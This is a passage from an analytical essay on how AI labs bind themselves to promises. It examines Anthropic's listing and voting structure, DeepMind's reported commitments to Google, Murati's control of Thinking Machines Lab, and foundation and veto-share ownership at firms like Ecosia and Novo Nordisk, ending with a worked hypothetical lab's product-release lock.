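Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years because they put up most of the money but have little power to correct bad management. Anthropic supports this complaint in its own filing, where it warns that the share structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

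Anthropic still sold about 980 million shares, up from a planned 825 million, at a price above its advertised range. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, that help explain why such objections seldom stop a sale. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The difference does not prove that unequal votes improve a company, since founders of the most promising companies can demand them and still find buyers.

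Safety critics had already faulted Anthropic's governance before the filing. A summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the trust and board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The listing addresses part of this criticism by giving outside shareholders very little formal power. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks well suited to corporate governance and not to AI safety. He also argues that the filing downplays both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

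Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. The warning would help directors who faced angry shareholders after holding back a model, but it does not require directors to hold anything back.

Anthropic's spending commitments, however, would make a pledge to release no products harder to keep. The Tech Portal reports that they total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's payments but only about 15% of the total. Some of the cloud contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the computing power. A board that stopped all sales would soon have to raise enormous sums or renegotiate those contracts, whoever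 elected it.

### The five questions for Anthropic since the listing

1. Rule: the directors' balancing duty is unchanged. The new share classes distribute votes and do not limit releases.

2. Enforcer: the trust can replace four directors. The listing also makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty, because a stake of $2 million is now enough. At the $83 offer price, that buys about 24,100 shares. When Anthropic was private, the required 2% of a company worth $1.1 trillion would have cost about $22 billion.

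3. Amendment: the founders control ordinary shareholder votes. They can probably change the trust's powers with the employees' support, but the exact vote is unconfirmed. A policy about releases still has no protection from the share structure, so the board could repeal it as it repealed the pause promise in February 2026.

4. Information: the public will learn promptly of changes to the board or the certificate. The trustees' rights to information depend on the trust agreement and on what management tells them.

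5. Remedy: the trust's directors can cancel a launch or dismiss the chief executive. A buyer of shares may be able to recover losses if the prospectus contained a false statement, though an honest change of plan would not normally count.

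## DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab: arrangements known from press reports

Anthropic disclosed its share terms in a public filing when it listed. The equivalent terms are private at Google's lab DeepMind and at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati launched in 2025. Most of what outsiders know about those terms comes from journalists, often citing anonymous sources.

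DeepMind's founders relied on promises from Google when it bought the company. Google reportedly promised to keep their AI away from militaries, but it now sells AI to them. Thinking Machines Lab relies on Murati, who can reportedly outvote the rest of her board. As far as outsiders know, neither lab has ever promised not to sell products.

### What DeepMind's founders got from Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google bought it in January 2014 for about $600 million. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, Hodson reported that Hassabis did not need to sell, because he had cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games, but Google offered far more money and computing power. Hassabis has said that Google readily accepted the lab's ethical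 red lines as part of the deal.

Press reports describe three promises.

The best-documented arrangement is DeepMind's ethics board. *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years after Google bought DeepMind, reported that Google had agreed to the board as part of the acquisition, to prevent abuse of its AI. It is less clear how independent the board was meant to be. In 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* placed it within the company, whereas TIME later called it independent.

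The second promise limited military use, but TIME has reported its wording in two ways. In 2024 TIME reported that Google had promised never to use DeepMind's AI for "military or surveillance purposes". A year later, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* gave the phrase as "military or weapons purposes". Police use of the technology to track protesters would break the first version but arguably not the second. Neither article quotes a contract or identifies who described the promise.

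The third promise concerned control of AGI. Hodson reported that DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab created it, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. This account rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. A second unnamed source said that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

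On paper, the Review Agreement was stronger than most of the arrangements at OpenAI or Anthropic because it covered the technology and not just the choice of directors. But Google became DeepMind's only shareholder, so it could normally replace DeepMind's directors with people who would agree to cancel the contract. Unless the founders or the panel members had signed in their own names, Google could have controlled both sides of the agreement.

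Even with a personal right to sue, the founders would have had reasons to hesitate. Hodson estimated Hassabis's stock from the sale at about £100 million, and a source close to the company suggested that Alphabet, Google's parent, had delayed the founders' payouts by two years.

### The ethics board and the health division

The ethics board seems to have done very little. TIME reported that it met only once before Google replaced it with a company-wide policy, the AI Principles. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher quoted in the 2026 commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, says the meeting was informal and took place in 2015.

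This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's 2019 report of an Ethics Board with "solid legal backing". There may have been two bodies, one to advise on ethics and one that would take charge only when AGI arrived. Or the unnamed source may have overstated the panel's strength. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without seeing the agreement.

DeepMind's health division, which Suleyman ran, is a better-documented example of a promise under pressure. The division built an app to warn hospital doctors when patients got worse. DeepMind expected to charge for it, so the lab was not avoiding products even then. In 2016 Suleyman wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In November 2018 Google took over the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Hodson learned about the notice period from freedom of information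 requests, so it is better supported than anything else in his account of DeepMind's governance.

DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. The takeover alone therefore did not prove that anyone had misused the data or broken a contract.

Suleyman had also set up an independent panel to review the health work. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought it was mostly for show, according to several unnamed people. They said he had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. The panel could embarrass DeepMind in public, but it could not stop Google from absorbing the division it reviewed.

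### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal form. Among other ideas, they sought a structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

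DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and spent £200 million on staff. Its main leverage was that its researchers might leave if Google treated them badly. But a founder who wanted to build AGI could not easily threaten to leave, because he needed Google's computers to build it.

Kirsch quotes Hassabis as saying that he then put his energy "into creating real trust" with Google instead. That approach can work while the people involved get on and want the same things, but it gives the lab nothing to enforce when they don't.

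### Gemini and the military contracts

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. By February 2026, Hassabis ran all of Google's AI work, including its Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind, which had worked mainly on research, was now building Google's flagship AI product.

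Google's rules on military work loosened in stages. The reported 2014 promise ruled out all military use. The 2018 AI Principles ruled out weapons but, as TIME pointed out, allowed other sales to armed forces. In early 2025 Google removed the section on military uses. Hassabis defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying "our values and our intent has not changed" and that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

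Google was already selling to military organisations before the rules changed. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter against these contracts. They asked for a new body to keep DeepMind's technology from military users. Three months later Google had met none of their requests, according to four unnamed people. One employee told TIME that such contracts were not "really our decision any more".

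In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to a Fortune (2026) article on a attempt by DeepMind's British staff to unionise. Nearly 600 Google employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. Employee protest had forced Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-surveillance programme, in 2018, but current and former staff told Fortune that workers had since lost much of their leverage.

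*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives the fullest account from a named insider. Alex Turner, a research scientist, sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but by Turner's account nothing came of it before Google signed the contract. Turner then resigned. He writes that the contract does not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He acknowledges that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

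In 2018, Hassabis and DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles haven't changed. Turner responds that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the weapons ban from Google's AI Principles.

### Which changes broke a known term

The 2014 promise on military use is the only reported term that Google's later conduct plainly contradicts, but the contract might contain an exception, or the founders might have agreed to end the promise.

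| Event | Term it may have broken | What outsiders can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The ethics board stopped meeting | Google's agreement to set up a board | Google abandoned the idea in practice. Whether it had to keep the board running is secret. |
| The independence talks failed in 2021 | None | No known breach, because Google had not agreed to a new legal form. |
| DeepMind merged with Google Brain and built Gemini | The Review Agreement | Impossible to judge. The agreement's definition of core AGI technology is secret. |
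| Google dropped its weapons ban in 2025 | None in the AI Principles themselves | No known breach. Google wrote the policy and could change it. |
| Google sold AI to armed forces | The 2014 promise on military use | A breach of the promise as TIME reported it. Whether it was a breach of contract is unknown. |

The merger makes the military promise harder to apply. Two formerly separate groups now build Gemini together, so Google could argue that Gemini is not the DeepMind technology it made promises about in 2014. A research-only lab that sells itself would need a contract that also covers whatever the buyer later builds with the lab's staff and ideas.

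*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* concludes that Google broke the promises it made at the sale. That is a fair moral judgement on the military promise. A breach would be much harder to prove in court, where someone would have to produce the agreement and show that they had a right to enforce it.

### Murati's control of Thinking Machines Lab

A founder who keeps control of her company does not need promises from an owner. In 2025 The Information reported that Murati was close to raising $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab at a $10 billion valuation. Documents shown to potential investors gave her one more board vote than all the other directors combined.

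On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the other four directors one each, so she would win 5–4 even if all of them opposed her. Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, described this as a full veto over decisions such as selling the company or firing executives. Murati could also approve decisions alone, which a veto would not allow.

The founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of standard shares, according to Fortune (2025), which repeated The Information's reporting. If the team owned 10 of every 1,000 shares, it would have 1,000 votes against 990 for everyone else. The founders could therefore sell 99% of the company and still win shareholder votes, as long as they voted together.

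The company declined to comment to Fortune. The documents described terms on offer before the funding round closed, so the final terms may differ. If the lab is a Delaware company, its certificate of incorporation should show them.

The evidence on its other arrangements is mixed:

| Claim | Best available source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Murati can outvote the board | Documents for investors, described by The Information | Company document, seen only through reporters |
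| Founders' shares carry 100 votes each | The Information, repeated by Fortune | Press report, no named source |
| The lab is a public benefit corporation | Cliffipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a copied encyclopedia article | Weak secondary source |
| Three founding-team members returned to OpenAI | A post by OpenAI executive Fidji Simo | Named source |
| Murati refused an offer from Meta | Press reports | No named source |

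The lab released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025, about eight months after the lab's launch (*Thinking Machines Lab*, a second encyclopedia copy, gives the date as 1 October). Customers use Tinker to adapt openly available language models to their own needs, and the lab does the computing on its own machines. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the lab released Inkling, a model that anyone can download, in July 2026. Neither release broke a known promise. If the reported terms are right, investors could not have used the board to force Murati to launch either one.

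### What the founders' departures reveal

Meta tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab in mid-2025, around the time it approached Safe Superintelligence. Murati refused an offer of $1 billion, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). That seems low for a company that investors valued at $10 billion or more, so the offer may not have been for the whole business.

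Meta then hired five of the founding members. Three others left for OpenAI, their former employer, in January 2026 (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Murati attributed the turnover to the fast pace of building a frontier lab, according to LatestLY's *Mira Murati Back on Spotlight*. Her board vote could block a sale of the company but could not keep staff from leaving, just as control of OpenAI had not helped its directors in November 2023.

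If the founders who left for Meta and OpenAI kept their 100-vote shares, employees of those companies could hold a large part of the lab's votes. A company can prevent this by converting such shares into ordinary ones when a founder leaves. It is not publicly known whether Thinking Machines Lab does so.

Reflecting on OpenAI in 2026, Murati herself told an interviewer that governance "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances. She presented her lab's sharing of tools and knowledge as part of the answer. This sharing lets outsiders examine the lab's work, but it does not give anyone voting power to oppose her.

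### Why founder control is not a lock

Suppose the founder of Larkfield AI, the invented research-only lab, has Murati's reported board vote. In 2027 her four fellow directors want to launch a chatbot because money is short. She votes no and wins 5–4, so the pledge survives. With one vote per director, she would have lost 4–1. In 2029 she decides that a launch would be good for safety, or she gets tired of fundraising, and she can approve it by the same 5–4 margin over the other directors' objections.

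If a charity also holds a right to refuse any launch, the result in 2027 is the same. In 2029, however, the founder has to persuade the charity, which has no shares to sell and no staff to pay. The pledge can still end, but only if two parties with different interests agree.

An investor quoted by Fortune objected that founder control defeats the purpose of a board, which is to supervise major decisions such as a sale. He was worried about investors' money, but the objection applies equally to a pledge, because directors who cannot outvote the founder can only argue or resign.

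Founder control also depends on how long one person stays in the job. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successors will have to win again anything he had secured through personal trust with Google's leaders. Anthropic reduces this risk by spreading its founder votes among seven people, while Safe Superintelligence has not disclosed how much depends on Sutskever.

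The best argument for founder control is that a founder who understands the technology can refuse a tempting offer the same day, while an outside trustee may learn of it too late or misunderstand it. DeepMind's experience also shows that an outsider is useful only if it does not profit from breaking the promise. Google had promised restraint, owned the lab that was supposed to hold it to that promise, and sold the resulting products.

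### The five questions for both labs

1. Rule: Google reportedly promised to keep DeepMind's AI from military use and to put AGI under a separate board. No known term stopped DeepMind from building products. Thinking Machines Lab has no known restriction on products either.

2. Enforcer: DeepMind may have had a contract to sue on, but Google owns DeepMind. Whether the founders or the Ethics Board could sue in their own right is secret. At Thinking Machines Lab, Murati reportedly controls the board, so the other directors cannot overrule her. Shareholders could still sue over disloyalty or bad faith.

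3. Amendment: Google changed its AI Principles on its own. Who could change the 2014 terms is not public. Murati could reverse any ordinary board policy alone, if the reported terms took effect.

4. Information: DeepMind never named its ethics board's members. Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of how government customers use its systems, so even a willing enforcer might miss a breach. Thinking Machines Lab's investors may have bargained for regular reports, but those terms are private.

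5. Remedy: no court is known to have ruled on DeepMind's agreements, and the visible consequences of the military contracts were protests and at least one resignation. If Murati broke a promise about products, staff could leave and investors could refuse new money. Neither would give anyone else the power to cancel the launch.

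## Veto shares and foundation ownership outside AI

A founder can keep a promise from depending on her alone by giving an outside body some control over the company. AI labs have tried this for only a few years, but some European companies have done it for more than a century. A foundation took over the optics company Carl Zeiss after its founder died in 1888 and still owns it, as Thomas recounts in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (2022).

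These companies made promises that cost their owners money, such as never to sell the company or never to pay out its profits, but none promised to release no products. Most of them also earned enough to keep going without new investors, which a research-only lab can't do.

### How Ecosia's veto share works

Ecosia is a search engine that spends its profits on planting trees. Christian Kroll founded it in 2009 and promised never to sell it or take profits out of it. Until 2018 he could have gone back on that promise, just as a lab founder can withdraw a pledge made in a blog post. That year he and his co-owner, Tim, changed the company's legal structure so that nobody could sell shares at a profit or take profits out of the company, and nobody outside it could hold shares. Kroll called these restrictions "legally binding and irreversible" in his announcement, *Trees not profits*.

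The Purpose Foundation, a nonprofit in Basel, helped with the change. It holds veto shares in companies worldwide, and its Hamburg subsidiary does the same for companies based in Germany. In Purpose's standard model, the people who run the company hold 99% of the votes but have no right to its profits. An independent nonprofit holds the other 1% as a veto share, or golden share, which lets it block changes to the company's articles of association. The articles contain the restrictions and are roughly equivalent to a Delaware certificate of incorporation. If Ecosia's managers all voted to let themselves sell the company for a profit, the veto shareholder could still stop them.

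The veto holder can block a sale or an amendment but can't run the company. Thomas gives the example of a clothing manufacturer that promises to use clean production methods and later switches to cheaper, dirtier ones. Its managers only need to change suppliers, which the holder can't veto. Ecosia could likewise choose its planting projects badly without triggering a veto. Thomas also sees a risk in the American version of the model that managers who can't pay themselves dividends could raise their own salaries.

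There is no known public report of Purpose using a veto. Perhaps managers don't propose sales that they expect Purpose to block, or perhaps they have never wanted to sell. When Thomas wrote, no court had ruled on the American version as a whole, but he thought its separate parts were lawful in Delaware or could become so with small adjustments. No European Union country has a legal form made for such companies, so their lawyers have to adapt existing ones, according to Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership*.

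The reliability of a veto depends on its holder. The companies in which Purpose holds veto shares elect a council, which must approve the members of Purpose's three-member board and any change to Purpose's articles. This gives the companies some influence over the body that restrains them. A company that wanted to escape the veto would need support from others on the council, which might not be hard to find if many were short of money at once. Thomas adds that a holder could close down, change its policies or raise its fees, and that a company might struggle to find a replacement.

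Ecosia also needed the consent of its investor, Tim, to create the lock. He had put money in when nobody knew whether the business would work, and he gave up his right to get any of it back. Kroll told Sifted that if Tim had refused, the company might not have been able to buy him out. Safe Superintelligence's investors are unlikely to be as generous. Such a lock is much easier to create before a company takes investors' money.

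### Who controls Novo Nordisk and Bosch

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns or controls a business. It has no owners or members, and a founder who gives it a company cannot take the company back, according to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023). Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 of them in Denmark, about 400 of them economically significant.

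One of these foundations controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk through a wholly owned company, Novo Holdings. Each A share in Novo Nordisk has ten votes and each B share has one. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which make up about 24% of the shares and carry about 76% of the votes. With the B shares it also owns, Novo Holdings has 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares and require it to keep a controlling interest in the company. According to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, the foundation's purposes are to give the group's companies a stable basis for their business and research and to support scientific and humanitarian work. Boards of industrial foundations typically choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote them out.

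The Danish Business Authority, a public authority, checks that foundations like the Novo Nordisk Foundation follow the law and their own articles, according to that foundation's *Board Competency Profile*. The trust that holds Anthropic's Class T shares has no known public supervisor of this kind.

Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, holds 94% of the share capital of the German engineering company Bosch and receives dividends on it. The charity has transferred its votes to a separate trust company, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, which casts most of the votes at Bosch, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution*. The founder's family gave most of its stake to nonprofits after 2020 but kept 0.001% of the shares, with about 7% of the votes, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020).

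The charity has less reason to put higher dividends first when it can't vote for them, and the trust company has no grants to fund. The OpenAI Foundation, which holds both ordinary and Class N shares, both funds grants and votes its shares.

Bosch gives the trust company the task of protecting Bosch's long-term existence, particularly its financial independence. Outsiders will find it harder to establish who chooses the trust company's members and who could remove them. The charity, despite its name, is legally a limited liability company, so Germany's foundation regulators don't oversee it as they would an ordinary foundation.

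### Survival among Danish foundation-owned firms

The best evidence on how foundation-owned companies fare comes from Denmark, which has enough of them for statistical comparison. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) follows 394 foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with about 50,000 other limited liability firms. It excludes financial firms and very small ones.

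| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Share of firms alive at age 30 that are gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Firms that closed or merged during the study | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The foundation-owned firms averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so differences between the two groups could be due to size rather than ownership. Thomsen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only large firms, and most of the differences remained.

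Compared with family firms, the foundation-owned firms still had more of their owners' capital and more stable ownership, but the difference in closures and mergers was no longer statistically significant. Any owner that intends to stay for decades, foundation or not, may provide much of the benefit.

Foundations also cared about financial results. Their firms generally lost fewer managers than comparable firms, but this difference disappeared after a year of losses. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that foundation boards react quickly to bad results, perhaps because a family finds it harder to dismiss a relative. A lab with no products makes a loss every year, so its foundation would have to learn not to react to losses as these boards seem to.

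The study did not test whether longer time horizons improved financial results. Thomsen and colleagues cite earlier research in which foundation-owned companies competed successfully with others, which is some evidence that a company without profit-seeking owners can be run well.

### How selection could explain the result

A founder usually gives her company to a foundation late in the company's life, often when she retires or dies. Thomsen and colleagues put the company's typical age at transfer at around 30 years. Companies that failed before then could not become foundation-owned.

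Suppose 100 companies start in the same year and 60 fail within 30 years. The founders of ten of the survivors then give their companies to foundations. All ten foundation-owned companies lasted 30 years, compared with 30 of the other 90. The foundations didn't cause this difference, because they took ownership only after the 30 years had passed.

Thomsen and colleagues respond by comparing only firms that had already reached age 30. The gap is still large, with 30% of foundation-owned firms gone by age 60, compared with 80% of other firms. This comparison excludes early failures but doesn't account for founders' choices. A founder is more likely to set up a foundation if her company is profitable, has little debt and doesn't need outside money, and such companies would probably last longer under any owner. Thomsen and colleagues accept that such selection is very likely and that they cannot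 separate it from the effect of ownership with their data.

### Why survival is a poor measure of a kept promise

A company that lasted a century would count as a success in the Danish figures, even if it survived by abandoning everything its founder cared about.

This hardly matters for many industrial foundations, because keeping the company alive is a large part of what their founders asked for, but it matters a great deal for a research-only lab. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented lab, has six months of cash left and no investor will give it more. It can launch a chatbot and survive, or keep its pledge and close. A foundation with a duty to preserve the company, like the one Bosch gives its trust company, would have a strong reason to launch the chatbot.

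Larkfield's foundation would need written permission to let the company go out of business, and trustees who were prepared to use it. Larkfield therefore could not copy the purpose of a Danish or German foundation unchanged.

### How Etsy lost its social mission

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had a social mission but no binding mechanism to protect it. Thomas's account relies largely on reporting by The New York Times. Etsy started in 2005 as a conscientious alternative to Amazon and eBay. It was certified as a B Corp by B Lab, a private nonprofit that certifies companies that score well on their treatment of workers, customers, communities and the environment. This certification is separate from legal status as a benefit corporation.

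Etsy took tens of millions of dollars from venture capital firms, which pressed it to go public. When it did so in 2015, its managers insisted that the mission would continue. Soon afterwards the company renewed its certification with an exceptionally high score, but its share price fell steeply.

In 2017 Etsy's investors complained about weak sales growth. The board dismissed the longtime chief executive and replaced him with a former eBay executive. The company then disbanded the team that oversaw its social mission and cut its elaborate mission statement to "keep commerce human". B Lab's rules would have required Etsy to become a benefit corporation to keep its B Corp certificate, so Etsy let the certificate lapse. Users complained that mass-produced goods had flooded the site.

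Outside investors first gained enough influence over the directors that the rest of the mission depended on management decisions, which a new chief executive could reverse. The certificate could not prevent this because it was voluntary, and the only penalty for leaving was losing the label.

Becoming a benefit corporation earlier would probably not have preserved the old strategy, since directors could have weighed the mission and still dismissed the chief executive. A veto share alone would not have helped either, because it covers sales and amendments, not the replacement of an executive. The part of Ecosia's structure that would have made a difference is the rule that keeps votes with people inside the company, which the veto share protects from repeal.

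The investors had a reasonable complaint, though. By September 2021 Etsy's shares had risen more than 2,100% since the new chief executive was appointed, compared with 87% for the S&P 500. Thomas warns that managers whom nobody can remove may serve both the business and the mission badly. A more protected management might have kept Etsy's ideals but ruined the business.

### Why a lab without revenue is harder to lock

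Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership does not suit every company, because it requires a solid base of capital and enough cash flow to pay for much of the company's growth. Ecosia gets that cash flow from searches, but a research-only lab has to keep raising money from investors.

The clothing company Ziel, one of only two American companies that Thomas found using this type of veto share, had trouble raising even modest sums. Its founder had co-founded Shapeways, a 3D-printing business that raised nearly $50 million, but many potential investors in Ziel were unwilling to give up their votes and worried about their returns. Ziel appears to have found three investors in five years.

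The companies Thomas studied offer investors a limited return paid out of earnings. In his example, a company uses 30% of its after-tax profits to buy back investors' shares at five times the original price. If Larkfield raised $1 billion on those terms, it would owe investors up to $5 billion. If it made $2 billion a year after tax, it could pay them $600 million a year, and the buyback would take a little over eight years. If it released no products, it would pay them nothing, and they would have no ordinary vote with which to object.

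A famous lab may have less of a problem than Ziel's experience suggests. Thomas points out that investors often accept weak voting rights from well-known founders. But those founders have to keep their bargaining power through every funding round.

Repeated fundraising can also reduce a foundation's share of the votes. Suppose Larkfield's foundation starts, like Novo Holdings, with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes, and buys no new shares. In each round, the lab sells enough one-vote shares to give new investors a fifth of the company. The foundation would have about 53% of the votes after four rounds, but only 47% after the fifth. Novo Nordisk can avoid this by paying for research out of drug sales.

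Selling more shares does not weaken a veto share in this way, since its holder can still refuse an amendment. But an investor can make funding conditional on the holder giving up the veto. If a fund offered Larkfield $2 billion on those terms, the charity holding the veto would have to agree or risk the lab's collapse. Purpose could refuse a similar offer to Ecosia, knowing that people would still use the search engine. Larkfield's lock would weaken as the lab spent the cash from its last funding round.

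American law makes full foundation ownership even harder. Thomsen and colleagues report that it imposes heavy fines on foundations with a controlling interest of 20% or more in a business. A veto share avoids much of this difficulty because its holder needs very little of the company's capital.

### The five questions for Ecosia, Novo Nordisk and Bosch

1. Rule: Ecosia's owners cannot sell it for a profit or take money out. Novo Nordisk's foundation must keep control of the company, and Bosch's trust company must protect its independence. None of these rules limits what the companies may sell.

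2. Enforcer: the veto holder can refuse a change at Ecosia but cannot start one. The bodies that control Novo Nordisk and Bosch can use their votes to influence who runs the business. In Denmark a public authority also supervises the foundation.

3. Amendment: Ecosia's managers need the veto holder's consent to remove the restrictions. At Novo Nordisk and Bosch, ordinary investors do not have enough votes to remove the controlling owner.

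4. Information: a company that needs consent for a sale has to ask for it, so the veto holder should hear about the plan before it takes effect. Nothing similar alerts the holder to a change in daily business. A new product would count as daily business unless the articles also required consent for a launch.

5. Remedy: without the veto holder's consent, a change to Ecosia's articles should not take effect, which is better protection than damages afterwards. A foundation with a majority of the votes can replace directors, but it may do so because profits are too low.

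## A lock for a research-only lab, worked through

No AI lab has disclosed a binding rule against releasing products, but a founder could build one from tools that other companies already use. As an example, suppose investors value a lab called Larkfield AI at $30 billion. It has no revenue, holds $6 billion in cash and spends $3 billion a year, mostly on computing. Larkfield, its figures and its terms are all invented, and a real lock would need much longer documents.

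### Defining "product"

Larkfield's founder promised on her blog to "release no products". Her certificate of incorporation could instead forbid giving outsiders access to a model, paid or free, except for confidential safety testing. The two wordings give different answers for several things a lab might want to do:

| Activity | "No products" | No outside access |
|---|---|---|
| A paid API | Forbidden | Forbidden |
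| A free preview | Unclear, since nobody pays | Forbidden |
| A licence that lets an investor run the model | Unclear, since it is a private deal | Forbidden |
| Early access for a chip supplier | Unclear | Forbidden, unless it counts as safety testing |
| Trading shares with the lab's own model | Probably allowed | Allowed, since no outsider uses the model |

The chip supplier would probably try to use the testing exception. It wants to run the model on next year's chips, and it could describe this as a safety check on new hardware. Larkfield therefore admits only testers approved by an independent trust, which may not approve an investor, supplier or customer. Larkfield can still tell the supplier how much memory the model needs and how fast it runs.

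Trading is a harder case. If the model earned $3 billion a year on the stock market, that would cover all of Larkfield's costs and relieve the greatest pressure on the pledge, because investors could no longer threaten to stop funding the lab. But Larkfield would be using a powerful system in the outside world, and it would have a strong reason to keep the system running after a warning sign. A founder could reasonably allow trading or ban it. Larkfield's founder bans it, because she made the pledge to keep money out of decisions about safety.

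An investor might also ask for the training code instead of the finished model, and then build its own. The final article covers that too:

> Until the Release Date, the Corporation and any entity it controls shall not (a) give an outsider access to an AI model, its outputs or a service that uses it, whether or not for payment; (b) license or transfer the code, data or methods needed to build such a model; or (c) use such a model to earn income. The Corporation may give access to safety testers whom the Trust approves, and may publish research that is open to everyone.

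### A veto share held by a trust

Larkfield issues one veto share to the trust. The share has no claim on profits and normally elects no directors. Larkfield needs the trust's consent to loosen the article, merge, dissolve, sell its models or issue another veto share.

The trust has five trustees, who choose their own successors and may not own shares in any AI company. Each serves a single six-year term. Anthropic's trustees serve for one year at a time, which may be too short. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners", and expresses doubt that people on one-year terms will see themselves that way.

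Larkfield gives the trust $60 million at the start, which is 0.2% of the company's value. At a 4% return, this yields $2.4 million a year, enough for a few staff and an outside auditor. The trustees never have to ask Larkfield for money, so Larkfield cannot punish them by cutting their budget.

Somebody must also be able to sue the trustees if they neglect their job. Delaware law lets the creator of a purpose trust name an enforcer, and a court will appoint one if the creator doesn't. Anthropic named itself and certain long-standing shareholders as enforcers. Larkfield names two AI-safety charities, which have no financial reason to want a product launch.

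Morley and colleagues put Anthropic's certificate, trust agreement and main contracts with the trust under a single amendment process. Larkfield copies this so nobody can get around the pledge by amending whichever document is easiest to change. Larkfield leaves out Anthropic's "failsafe", which lets a large enough majority of shareholders act without the trustees.

### How many votes it takes to repeal the ban

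Any change to the article needs the trust's consent. Loosening it also takes 85% of the shareholders' votes, but tightening it takes only an ordinary majority, so that Larkfield can fix a loophole quickly.

Suppose every ordinary share has one vote, and in each funding round Larkfield sells enough new shares to give the buyers a quarter of the company. At today's valuation, a round of that size would raise $10 billion. The table shows each group's share of the votes, rounded, if nobody from an earlier round buys more:

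| Shareholders | Today | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 30% | 22.5% | 16.9% | 12.7% |
| Employees | 12% | 9% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Venture funds | 38% | 28.5% | 21.4% | 16% |
| Chip supplier | 20% | 15% | 11.3% | 8.4% |
| New investors | None | 25% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Everyone except the founders | 70% | 77.5% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

If repeal needed only a simple majority, the venture funds and the chip supplier could already outvote everyone else. With a 75% threshold, the founders could block repeal today but not after the next funding round. At 85%, they could block it until the third round. New funding rounds do not weaken the trust's veto.

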